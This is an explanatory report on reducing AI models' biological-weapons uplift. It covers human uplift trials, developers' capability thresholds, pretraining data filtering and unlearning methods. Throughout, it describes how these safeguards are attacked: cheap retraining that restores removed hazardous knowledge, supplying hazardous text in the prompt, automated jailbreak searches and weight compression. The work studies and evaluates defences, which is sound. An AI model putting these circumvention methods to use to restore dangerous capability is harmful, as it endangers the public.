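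Because so few people finished the central tasks, the researchers later combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The model gave an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. These estimates are less secure than the main result because the researchers chose the method after seeing how few participants had succeeded.

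The trial was too small given how few participants succeeded. Its designers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the central tasks. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that there was no difference.

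Large uplift in a trial like this would be much stronger evidence of hazard than any benchmark score. Small uplift would be reassuring if the estimate were precise, but only for the models, people and tasks in the trial. GovAI notes that nobody knows whether laboratory trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect. Active Site supplied a working laboratory, which an attacker might lack, but an attacker might also be more determined than a paid volunteer and have more than eight weeks.

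It is also uncertain how much a given uplift raises risk. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a finding of fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people.

### Why knowledgeable models can give little uplift

The AI evaluation group METR (2026) notes that the models available in the Active Site trial included OpenAI's o3, which had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The people using o3 might still have gained little, for several reasons.

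Some laboratory skills are hard to learn from text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may teach sterile technique, or how healthy cells look, better than a written conversation can. Novices may also not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. However, more use would not necessarily have helped, since people who used AI heavily did no better at cell culture.

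The models also made mistakes. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and the think tank RAND, re-examined the DNA assembly task. In the original analysis, 56 members of the AI group had requested the correct materials but only 12 had made the correct DNA. This suggested that the success rate at the bench was 21% and that poor laboratory skills were the main obstacle.

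But many of the 56 had requested several DNA fragments, of which only some were correct. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked the participants' notebooks, they found that only 29 people had used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt. Of those 29, 12 succeeded (41%). The other participants might have failed at the bench anyway, so 41% may be too high, but poor bench skills clearly don't explain every failure. Choosing fragments is a computational problem, and 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes found in the transcripts, so a repeat of the trial might find more uplift.

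Researchers disagree about how long the remaining skills take to learn. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people can learn basic techniques such as pipetting within weeks, even without supervision, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They believe the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills. The Active Site results partially support this view. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be difficult, but very few people completed the whole sequence.

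Completing a sequence is much harder than completing any one step. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, imagines seven steps that each have a 50% chance of success. The chance of completing them all is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%. If AI raises the chance on three of these steps to 90%, the overall chance becomes 0.9³ × 0.5⁴, or about 4.6%. That is nearly six times higher, but the attempt would still fail more than 95% of the time. In real attempts, people can repeat a failed step, and a skilled person is likely to do well at several. The calculation still shows why a developer should report the success rate as well as the uplift, because a large multiple of a very small chance may still be small, although a small chance matters more if many people try.

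### The thresholds now in force

Developers' capability thresholds describe what a model could help someone do in the world, so no test measures them directly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has two for chemical and biological weapons:

- **CB-1, non-novel weapons.** The model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.
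- **CB-2, novel weapons.** The model can substitute for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to new weapons, with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A well-funded team could use it in place of one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

For CB-2, Anthropic compares the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. If the comparison team could instead use last year's best model, each new release might appear to add little, even if the total help available had grown enormously.

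OpenAI also has two capability levels. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while one with "Critical" capability could introduce unprecedented ones. In biology, a model that helps a novice recreate a known threat would amplify an existing pathway, and one that helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent could open a new one.

Google DeepMind's equivalents are the critical capability levels in its Frontier Safety Framework. In the 2025 version, a model reaches the level for biological and similar weapons if it gives people with low or medium resources enough uplift to increase expected harm on a severe scale.

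### Ruling danger in and out

A developer rules a threshold in when the evidence shows that a model has reached it, and out when the evidence shows that the model has not, but often the evidence shows neither.

Suppose a company set its threshold at a doubling of novices' success on a typical laboratory task. It would want the whole interval around its estimate to lie above 2 before concluding that the models had reached the threshold, and below 2 before concluding that they had not. Active Site's interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes 2, so the company could draw neither conclusion. The same result would rule out a fivefold increase for the models and tasks tested.

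Real thresholds have no such number. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed one. Its staff must combine benchmark scores, trials and expert opinion into a judgement, and two careful groups could reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

In cybersecurity, evaluators can get closer to measuring the actual harm by letting a model attack real software in an isolated system. Even there, OpenAI concluded in 2026 that it could not rule out Critical capability. In biology, evaluators must rely on proxies, so uncertainty is likely to persist even if the tests improve.

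### Intermediate warning levels

Because of this limit on testing, a developer needs evidence about almost the entire process of making a weapon to conclude that a model has crossed a threshold such as CB-2. The developer can conclude that the model has not crossed it by pointing to just one step where the model's help is missing or uncertain. A company acting in good faith could therefore keep concluding that the threshold has not been crossed even as evidence of danger accumulates.

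One proposal is to keep the existing thresholds as red lines and add warning levels below them. Each warning level would address one bottleneck and be based on something a company can measure, such as how quickly people finish a task with the model or how often an expert has to correct it. For example, a company might promise to extend its classifiers to a technique if novices using the model mastered it in half the usual time. Making this promise before seeing the results would make it harder for the company to explain them away.

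The proposal doesn't define the levels, and defining them would be difficult. Someone has to decide which bottlenecks matter, and Olvera's argument implies that removing one may change little while the others remain. Benchmarks saturate quickly, so a trigger based on a score could soon apply to every new model. Trials with people are more informative, but GovAI observes that rigorous long-term studies don't fit commercial release schedules. It recommends running them on a separate schedule, ideally every six months, so a company would often have to apply results from an older model to a new one. Triggers that are too sensitive would also restrict legitimate research for little benefit.

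In the Active Site trial, the level chosen for a trigger could have determined whether it was met. The AI group did no better than the internet group at completing the central tasks, so a trigger based on completion would not have been met. A trigger based on progress through the intermediate steps might have been, because the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22. That would have been an early warning if people who get further with AI eventually finish, and a false alarm if they don't, but the eight-week trial was too short to establish which.

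## Filtering the training data

To filter training data, a developer has to pick out hazardous text from hundreds of millions of documents. Leading developers publish few details of their filters. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI attributes this to competition and worries about copyright. Most public evidence therefore comes from research models far smaller than commercial ones.

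### The Deep Ignorance pipeline

In the most detailed of these studies (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch. The models differed only in the filter applied to their training text, so differences in their scores can be traced to the filter.

The team began with examples of what to remove. The creators of WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, had collected 24,453 scientific papers related to its biology questions. A language model went through most of these papers and extracted technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. A second pass removed irrelevant terms, leaving a blocklist of 6,178.

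Software then searched every document for these terms, which was practical because searching for words takes very little compute. Any document with fewer than two of the terms went into the training data without further checks. This included about 92% of the web documents.

A blocklist used alone removes a lot of harmless text. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, it caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The pipeline therefore passes flagged documents to a classifier, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled examples. Most of the hazardous examples were scientific papers, so the team had a language model rewrite them as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the same content in other kinds of text.

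The classifier reads a long document in chunks and rejects the whole document if any chunk scores above a threshold. The team set this threshold low, at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. The pipeline then removed about 5% of the documents intended for the last stage of training. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed only 2%.

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights) on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). The first 500 billion came from the web, and the last 50 billion included more scientific and instructional text. For the models trained on filtered data, the team used some documents twice to make up for those removed.

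The most compute-intensive version of the pipeline added 0.83% to the computation needed to train one model. Filtering therefore takes less than a hundredth of the computation of the second pretraining run that a late decision would require.

### Scores before and after filtering

WMDP scores overstate what a model knows, because some of the questions can be answered correctly without the relevant knowledge. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%. Three other language models all picked the right answer to 405 of the 1,273 biology questions without seeing the question, so O'Brien and colleagues used only the other 868. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare them. Random guessing scores 25% on both the 868 questions and this version.

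| Filter | 868 multiple-choice questions | Answers rated separately | MMLU (57 general subjects) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, with classifier in the last stage only | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

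When the models rated each answer separately, filtering reduced their scores to roughly chance. But on multiple-choice questions, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance and the best filtered model 9 points above, so half of the advantage over guessing remained. Some of that may reflect skill at multiple-choice tests, and some may be knowledge that the model pieced together from the biology that the filter permitted.

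The general scores barely changed, although the blocklist alone removed between 8% and 10% of the documents. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the same work, concludes that developers should worry more about removing too little than too much. That may be too optimistic for biology, because the finding of no damage concerns unrelated subjects, and a broad exam like MMLU would hardly show a loss confined to immunology or vaccine design.

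The models were also weak by current standards. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the original WMDP biology questions, while GPT-6 Astra scores 84.8% on WMDP. Filtering might have less effect on a model that can fill gaps in its knowledge by reasoning.

### Resistance to further training

O'Brien and colleagues tested how easily an attacker could restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on the WMDP papers for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. Models protected by circuit breaking, an unlearning method, reached the unfiltered model's score after a small amount of the same training. Even training on harmless Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous knowledge.

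Overcoming this resistance costs little. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such training run costs about $50 in computing time and that an attacker could reverse the filter for less than $100. The filtered models were still behind at the end of a run, so a full recovery might cost more, but hardly enough to deter a serious attacker. In their own experiment, Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of specialised protein models, then restored the lost performance with at most about $80 of computing, even in the largest model.

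For an attacker, suitable data may be harder to get than computing time. WMDP's questions and papers cost more than $200,000 to put together, and they are only a proxy for dangerous material, which would take more expertise to assemble. EleutherAI therefore claims that filtering is tamper-resistant, not tamper-proof, and hopes that this will be enough against attackers who lack data. The study's lead author, Kyle O'Brien, worries that companies expect more of it. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, he predicts that aggressive filtering may work for a time but won't hold up as models become more capable.

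Developers may be able to strengthen a filter during pretraining. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that deliberately made the model worse at predicting medical text. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone to bring a 1-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one. If the cost of a $100 attack rose by the same multiple, the attack would still cost only about $2,000, but finding 20 times as much specialist text could be an obstacle.

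### Hazardous text supplied in the prompt

Filtering does not stop a model from understanding hazardous text that a user gives it. O'Brien and colleagues generated 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance on the questions alone, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this improvement, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

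This matters because many models can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if hazardous information is easy to find, a person can find it without the model, so the model adds little. That argument is convincing for a fact stated in an abstract, but less so when someone needs several papers combined or explained in simpler terms. The experiment can't show whether the argument holds in those cases, because the team designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract.

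### Anthropic's filtering experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tested filtering at Anthropic on a wider range of hazards, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six kinds of classifier, from a search for dangerous names to a large language model with written instructions. A small language model trained on labelled examples performed almost as well as the large one and needed little enough compute to run on all the pretraining data. They then pretrained pairs of models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, with equal numbers of documents.

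Filtering lowered the WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance and filtering removed 2.9 of those points. Performance on general knowledge, prose and code did not decline significantly. When the team made the filter more aggressive, performance declined most on ordinary chemistry and biology.

The results point in the same direction as those of *Deep Ignorance*, but they are weaker evidence. The model scored 33.7% on a four-option test, so it had very little knowledge of the subject to begin with, and the team did not try to restore what the filter had removed.

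### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document-level filter must keep or discard each document whole. If a long article about farming includes two sentences on treating an infection, the filter can remove them only by discarding the rest of the article too. Rathi and Radford avoid this problem by filtering individual tokens.

The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, and medicine was the subject to be filtered out. A classifier marked each token in the training data as medical or not. In one version of the method, called loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens as context but doesn't learn to predict them. In the other, called removal, a placeholder replaces the medical tokens, so the model neither reads them nor learns to predict them.

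For the largest model, removal made training on medicine over 7,000 times less efficient, meaning that a model trained on unfiltered data could have learned to predict medical text equally well with less than a seven-thousandth of the computation. Document filtering made training about 30 times less efficient. On two sets of medical exam questions, the models trained on filtered data scored near chance.

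Token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology and had no noticeable effect on other sciences. For the same loss of medical ability, it reduced biology performance less than document filtering did.

The figure of 7,000 does not measure how much effort an attacker would need to undo the filtering. When Rathi and Radford retrained the models on medical papers, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much text to recover as one treated with RMU, a leading unlearning method. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU model, a far smaller advantage than *Deep Ignorance* found over circuit breaking.

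### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Every filter makes mistakes, and in Rathi and Radford's tests, even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. Selective gradient masking (SGTM), the method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), tolerates more of these errors. The model still trains on the hazardous text, but SGTM directs what it learns into a small set of parameters, which the researchers then delete.

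Before training, the developer reserves part of the network for hazardous text. When the model reads text labelled as hazardous, it uses the whole network to make predictions, but training changes only the reserved part. For clearly harmless text, the developer switches off the reserved part so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. Text with an uncertain label can change the whole network. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

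Mislabelled text does less damage than in ordinary filtering because the network begins to specialise. Once the reserved part has learned some of the hazardous subject from labelled text, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes the same part. Shilov and colleagues measured this effect by trying to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on stories in English and Spanish. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

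They also trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, using SGTM to remove biology. They compared it with a narrow filter that discarded only biology articles and a broad one that also discarded medicine, chemistry and environmental science. SGTM removed more biology than either filter. It preserved more of the neighbouring subjects than the broad filter but less than the narrow one. It needed 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

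An attacker had to train the SGTM model on 92 million tokens of biology to restore the lost ability. The model trained on broadly filtered data also required 92 million, the one trained on narrowly filtered data 85 million, and the RMU model only 13 million. These results are encouraging, but the models were very small, and none was large enough for a useful WMDP score. The researchers measured only how well the models predicted text.

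Roland and colleagues extended the idea to models with up to 5 billion parameters, with a separate removable module for each of four subjects. Their method, GRAM, removed knowledge about as well as filtering when every document had a correct label, and much better when half the labels were missing. In that case, the document-filtered model still predicted text in the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model that had done 85% of its training, compared with 60% for GRAM. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* notes that the company has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so.

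### Whether filtering makes refusals harder to train

Some researchers think a model needs to know about harmful material in order to refuse it properly. The evidence comes mainly from research on toxic language. In studies that O'Brien and colleagues review, filtering out toxic text sometimes left models easier to manipulate, even after safety training.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this applies to tendencies but not to precise knowledge. A model can learn to be abusive from many kinds of text without any particular knowledge, but it can't explain a specialised laboratory method unless it has learned the details, which appear in relatively few documents. This explanation is plausible, but they offer it as a hypothesis.

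To test refusals, Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The token-removal model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The loss-masking model refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

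One possible reason token removal helps is that the model only has to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text. But the filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, even though they could tell medicine from other subjects. Filtering might therefore make it harder to teach a model OpenAI's policy of answering dual-use questions only in general terms.

The effect on refusals seems to depend on the kind of filter. The disadvantage appeared with document filtering, also used in *Deep Ignorance* and in Anthropic's experiment. O'Brien and colleagues did not instruction-tune their models, so their results can't show whether the same problem would arise with hazardous biology.

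### Estimating the hazard before pretraining

Developers choose a filter before the finished model exists, so they have to estimate the hazard from the previous model, small trial models, or an audit of the training text.

The previous model is the easiest to use because its baseline already exists. If the new model will learn from similar text, a high hazard score for the previous model is a good reason to expect a high score for the new one. A low score is less reassuring, since a larger model may learn more from the same documents. In the study by Maiwald and colleagues, the largest unfiltered protein model was much better than the smallest at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The previous model may also have scored low because its developer had filtered its data. In that case, dropping the filter because of the low score would bring the hazard back.

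A developer can test a filter by training one small model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, then comparing them. But small models may know too little for the comparison to work. Rathi and Radford gave their smaller models exam questions, and even the unfiltered ones were too weak to show whether filtering had any effect. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes and found that filtering significantly reduced the ability to predict viral mutations only in the two largest, so a developer who tested only the smaller ones might have concluded that the filter was useless.

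Roland and colleagues also found that filtering became more effective as models grew, so small trials probably understate its benefits. But the trend may not continue indefinitely. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, and no public experiment has tested this at the size of a leading commercial model.

To audit the training text, the developer runs a classifier over it and counts what the classifier flags. This shows where the hazardous material is, which the other two methods can't do, but the count depends heavily on the classifier. More than half of what the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist flagged was harmless, so a count based on it would overstate the amount of hazardous material.

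In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier that ranked highest in preliminary tests was a large language model with written instructions. But when Chen and colleagues used it to double-check documents flagged by the smaller classifier, the model trained on the filtered data had a slightly higher hazardous score. They suspect that the artificial documents in the preliminary tests were too unlike real training data. An audit can also miss short passages in unrelated documents. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned some French from phrases scattered through English web pages.

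Developers can avoid relying entirely on these estimates by filtering by default and teaching the restricted material later if it turns out to be safe or necessary. Roland and colleagues tested a version of this called model branching, in which copies of a filtered model each receive further training on one restricted subject. The copies performed about as well as models pretrained separately. Shilov and colleagues, citing earlier research, caution that models may not learn material as well when it is added late.

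SGTM and GRAM let a developer postpone the decision further. The developer could train one model, run the baseline assessment with the reserved parameters in place, then delete them and run the assessment again. Comparing the two sets of scores would show how hazardous the knowledge is and how much useful knowledge is lost with it, before the developer chooses which version to release.

### Baseline results that favour filtering

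Filtering is easiest to justify when a model's high score on a hazard assessment comes from text that the developer can identify. One sign of this is that the model recalls obscure facts but solves new problems poorly. If an audit also finds those facts in a limited set of papers, and a trial model trained without those papers scores lower, the developer has good reason to expect a filter to work.

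These comparisons should be made topic by topic. Filtering made the largest protein model that Maiwald and colleagues tested worse at predicting viral sequences, and retroviruses accounted for about three-quarters of that loss. For some other families of viruses, filtering hardly changed the model's predictions of mutation effects. Filtering tended to have more effect where the unfiltered model had been better, so a fall in the average score could hide hazardous topics that the filter had barely affected.

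Filtering is also a better choice when hazardous knowledge is not closely entangled with benign knowledge. If a trial filter lowers the benign biology scores as well as the hazardous score, the developer can try a narrower filter or one that works on individual tokens.

The argument for filtering is much stronger if the developer plans to release the model's weights. Other safeguards are easy to remove from a downloaded model, so even limited resistance to tampering is valuable. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, O'Brien and colleagues still recommend filtering as an extra layer, because classifiers won't stop every attack. However, the developer of such a model has alternatives to filtering and can change them after release.

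### Baseline results that count against filtering

Filtering is less promising if the model works out hazardous answers from general knowledge, because a developer might have to discard much of ordinary biology to remove that ability. One sign would be a score that rises sharply when the model has more time to reason. Another would be success on problems whose answers appear in no document, which the Virology Capabilities Test aims to provide. A high score on that test is therefore a weaker argument for filtering than a high score on WMDP.

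Access to search also weakens the case for filtering. A developer can estimate how much by testing a filtered trial model with and without search. If search restores most of the hazard score that filtering removed, filtering will do little to make the finished product safer unless the developer also controls what the model can look up.

The remaining objection is that some users need the knowledge that filtering removes. Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it gives every user the same reduced model. EleutherAI suggests giving trusted users a database of the removed material, which a filtered model can use because it still understands hazardous text in its prompt. This would work better for questions whose answers are in a few documents than for work that requires broad expertise.

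Another approach keeps the hazardous knowledge in the model and controls when the model uses it. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes training a model to give hazardous answers only after a special marker and to refuse without it. The developer's own software inserts the marker, and a user who types it into a prompt gets a refusal. This could serve approved researchers without a second model, but it depends on the developer controlling the software, because someone who had downloaded the weights could insert the marker themselves.

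## Unlearning after training

Unlearning changes the weights of a finished model, so a developer who discovers a hazard late can avoid a second pretraining run. On the small models that researchers usually study, unlearning can take less than half an hour.

### The general objective

Most methods use two collections of text. The forget set contains examples of the knowledge to remove, such as papers on hazardous virology. The retain set contains material the model should still handle well. Training then adjusts the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

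Loss = F + α × R

F is small when the model does badly on the forget set, and R is small when it does well on the retain set. The developer chooses α, which sets the weight given to preserving useful knowledge.

The simplest approach trains the model to predict the forget set worse and the retain set better. A model can always get worse at prediction, so this training has no natural stopping point. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, warn that simply raising the error on the forget set makes training unstable and can ruin the model's general abilities. Later methods mostly differ in how they define F.

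### Representation misdirection

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the method that later researchers most often try to beat. It acts on the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token and passes to the next layer. At one chosen layer, RMU defines the two parts of the loss as follows:

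F = average of ‖h′(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t in the forget set

R = average of ‖h′(t) − h(t)‖² over the tokens t in the retain set

- h(t) is the original model's activation for token t, and h′(t) is the activation of the model being changed.
- u is a list of random numbers, scaled to length 1, that stays the same throughout training.
- c sets the size of the target.
- ‖…‖² is the squared distance between two activations.

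Minimising F pushes the activations for all hazardous text towards the same meaningless target, c·u, so the later layers can't distinguish between hazardous sentences. Minimising R keeps the activations for harmless text where they were. According to *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024), RMU works well when c is larger than the normal size of the activations for hazardous text.

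Li and colleagues changed the weights in only three layers. Their forget set for biology was the papers that the WMDP questions were based on, and they did not train on the questions. They tested three models. Random guessing would score 25% on every test below.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU (general) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
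| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

The team also had 122 biology questions it considered too sensitive to publish. Zephyr scored about the same on these as on WMDP, both before and after unlearning, so the effect was not limited to the published questions.

### Damage to neighbouring subjects

Zephyr's overall MMLU score dropped only slightly, but its scores in virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to the hazards, fell sharply. Its scores in college biology and computer science held steady.

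The retain set was partly responsible, because Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles, which gave RMU little indication of which virology to keep. They had also collected harmless biology text, but RMU worked better with a retain set very different from the forget set, because similar text could teach the model what it was supposed to forget.

*Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) describes PINT, a newer method intended to be more precise. It reduces the statistical dependence between the model's final activations and the next token in the forget set. The activations can still vary between sentences, as long as they no longer help the model predict the hazardous text. The researchers tested PINT on a model that had learned the occupations and university subjects of 1,024 fictitious people. They tried to remove the occupations of 256 of these people but keep their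 university subjects. Both RMU and PINT reduced accuracy on occupations to about chance. Accuracy on university subjects fell from 99% to 19% with RMU, but only to 97% with PINT.

PINT also lowered the WMDP cybersecurity score of Llama-3-70B, a much larger model, from 53.0% to 27.6%, while its MMLU score fell from 75.2% to 75.0%. The result is impressive, but an MMLU average could hide a loss like the one RMU caused in computer security. Occupations and university subjects are also much easier to separate than vaccine research and weapons research.

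### Suppression and removal

A model that scores at chance after unlearning may have lost the knowledge or may still hold it in a form it can't use, which researchers call suppression. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it changes only three layers.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed the difference with small models of 100 million parameters. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs in both languages were almost identical. Judging by its outputs, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean.

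Next, the team trained both models on Korean text. The formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the one that had never seen it, so traces of the language must have survived in its weights. The team found the same pattern when they tried to remove multiplication and division from a model trained on arithmetic.

A score at chance therefore can't show whether unlearning has removed the knowledge. In this experiment, even a perfect match with a model that never had the knowledge was not enough to show that it was gone.

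### Testing whether the knowledge can be recovered

Evaluators test for suppressed knowledge by trying to recover it. The mildest tests change only the prompt, for example by adding worked examples. Stronger tests use a probe, a simple statistical model, to find the missing answers in the activations. The most demanding tests retrain the model, either on hazardous text or on harmless text that might accidentally restore the knowledge. Evaluators may also compress the weights by rounding them, which can undo small changes.

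RMU did well on the milder tests. Probes scored only slightly above chance, and an automated jailbreak search failed after 2,500 steps, although it had succeeded on the original model in fewer than 50. Li and colleagues tried this search on only one question from each field. Retraining was much more effective, as Shilov and colleagues found when they compared RMU with SGTM. Retraining also easily reversed SimNPO, another common method. Tang and Khanna found that 32 steps undid more than half of its effect.

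Any model can learn facts that an evaluator teaches it, so the evaluator should retrain the model on some hazardous facts and test it on others. If the model also recovers the untaught facts, it probably had them all along. Lee and colleagues also tried several training settings and reported the one that recovered the most.

### RepSelect

In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) offer an explanation for why unlearning is so easy to reverse. They took the activations that hazardous text produces and ranked the directions by how much the activations varied along each. The strongest directions represented broad ideas such as "virus", and even common words such as "the", which also occur in harmless text. The weaker directions represented more specific facts.

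Older unlearning methods and an attacker's retraining both concentrated their changes in the strongest directions. Of the changes within the directions analysed in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the 50 strongest directions received 34% of the attacker's, 33% to 41% of the older methods', and about 6% of RepSelect's. Older methods therefore damage general knowledge and make their changes where retraining will overwrite them. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) independently gives a similar explanation for RMU's weakness.

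RepSelect calculates how the weights would have to change to make the hazardous text less likely, shrinks the parts of that change that lie in the 512 strongest directions, and applies the rest in a single step. The researchers measured the average probability that the model gave to each token of the correct answer, which is not comparable with a multiple-choice score. NPO, which lowers the probability of the forget set relative to the original model, was the best of the older methods on this test.

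| Llama-3.1-8B, hazardous biology | Original model | After NPO | After RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 16.0% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| After retraining on hazardous facts | 16.8% | 14.8% | 3.8% |
| After retraining on ordinary biology | 16.6% | 14.2% | 2.1% |
| After compression to 4 bits | 14.7% | 14.0% | 1.9% |

RepSelect removed 14.0 points, and the most effective attack restored 1.8 of them, or about 13%. MMLU barely changed, from 64.0% to 63.8%. NPO looks especially weak here because the researchers stopped every method once it had changed the model's predictions on ordinary text by a small, fixed amount. Even when they relaxed this limit, the older methods left the probability above 11% after retraining. RepSelect reached 0.5% at the loosest limit, but the model lost much of its general ability.

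These are the best recovery results among the methods described here, but the task was narrow. The forget set had 567 sentences paraphrasing the answers to 189 questions, including those in the final test. The attacker retrained the model on 282 sentences covering half of the questions, and the researchers tested it on the other half. This is a sound way to detect suppressed knowledge, but it doesn't show that RepSelect can remove knowledge of a whole field or withstand an attack as large as the one on the *Deep Ignorance* models.

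### Distilling the unlearned model

Lee and colleagues take a different approach, based on a third model in their Korean experiment. This model started with random weights and learned only by imitating the English-only model, a process called distillation. When the team later taught it Korean, it learned about as slowly as the English-only model. Distillation seems to pass on a model's behavior without the abilities it has suppressed.

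A developer could therefore unlearn the hazard, distil the result into a fresh model, and discard the original. This costs about as much as training a new model, so the researchers also tested a cheaper version called UNDO. It starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

Starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

In this formula, α controls how much of the old model to destroy (it is unrelated to the α in the unlearning loss), and β controls the amount of noise. Distillation then repairs the copy. More damage makes the knowledge harder to recover, but the repair requires more computation. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted retraining as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

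Those results come from the small language and arithmetic models. The team also applied UNDO to the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2-2B to remove the knowledge that WMDP tests. UNDO made this knowledge harder to restore in both biology and cybersecurity, but the average MMLU score was 4.88% lower, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame the brief repair, which used 0.015% as much text as the original training. That is plausible, but testing it would require a longer repair.

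UNDO takes so much compute that it removes much of the reason for choosing unlearning over filtering. It is easier to justify when a developer already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one, because unlearning first adds little compute. RepSelect needs far less compute, and Sondej and colleagues present it as evidence that unlearning can last without distillation. The two methods still need to be tested against the same large attack.

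### Baseline results that favour unlearning

Unlearning is a reasonable choice when a baseline assessment late in development reveals a narrow hazard. The developer should be able to describe the hazard with a forget set, such as the literature on a few techniques. As with filtering, this is much harder if the model derives its answers from general biology.

Low entanglement matters for both methods, but developers can test for it more directly with unlearning, because they can apply unlearning to a copy of the actual model and repeat the baseline assessment. They should also retrain the copy to check that little of the hazardous knowledge returns.

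Li and colleagues decided against unlearning chemistry because they weren't sure the safety benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. They were also cautious about cybersecurity, where defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. They suggest giving the public the unlearned model and giving approved researchers the original.

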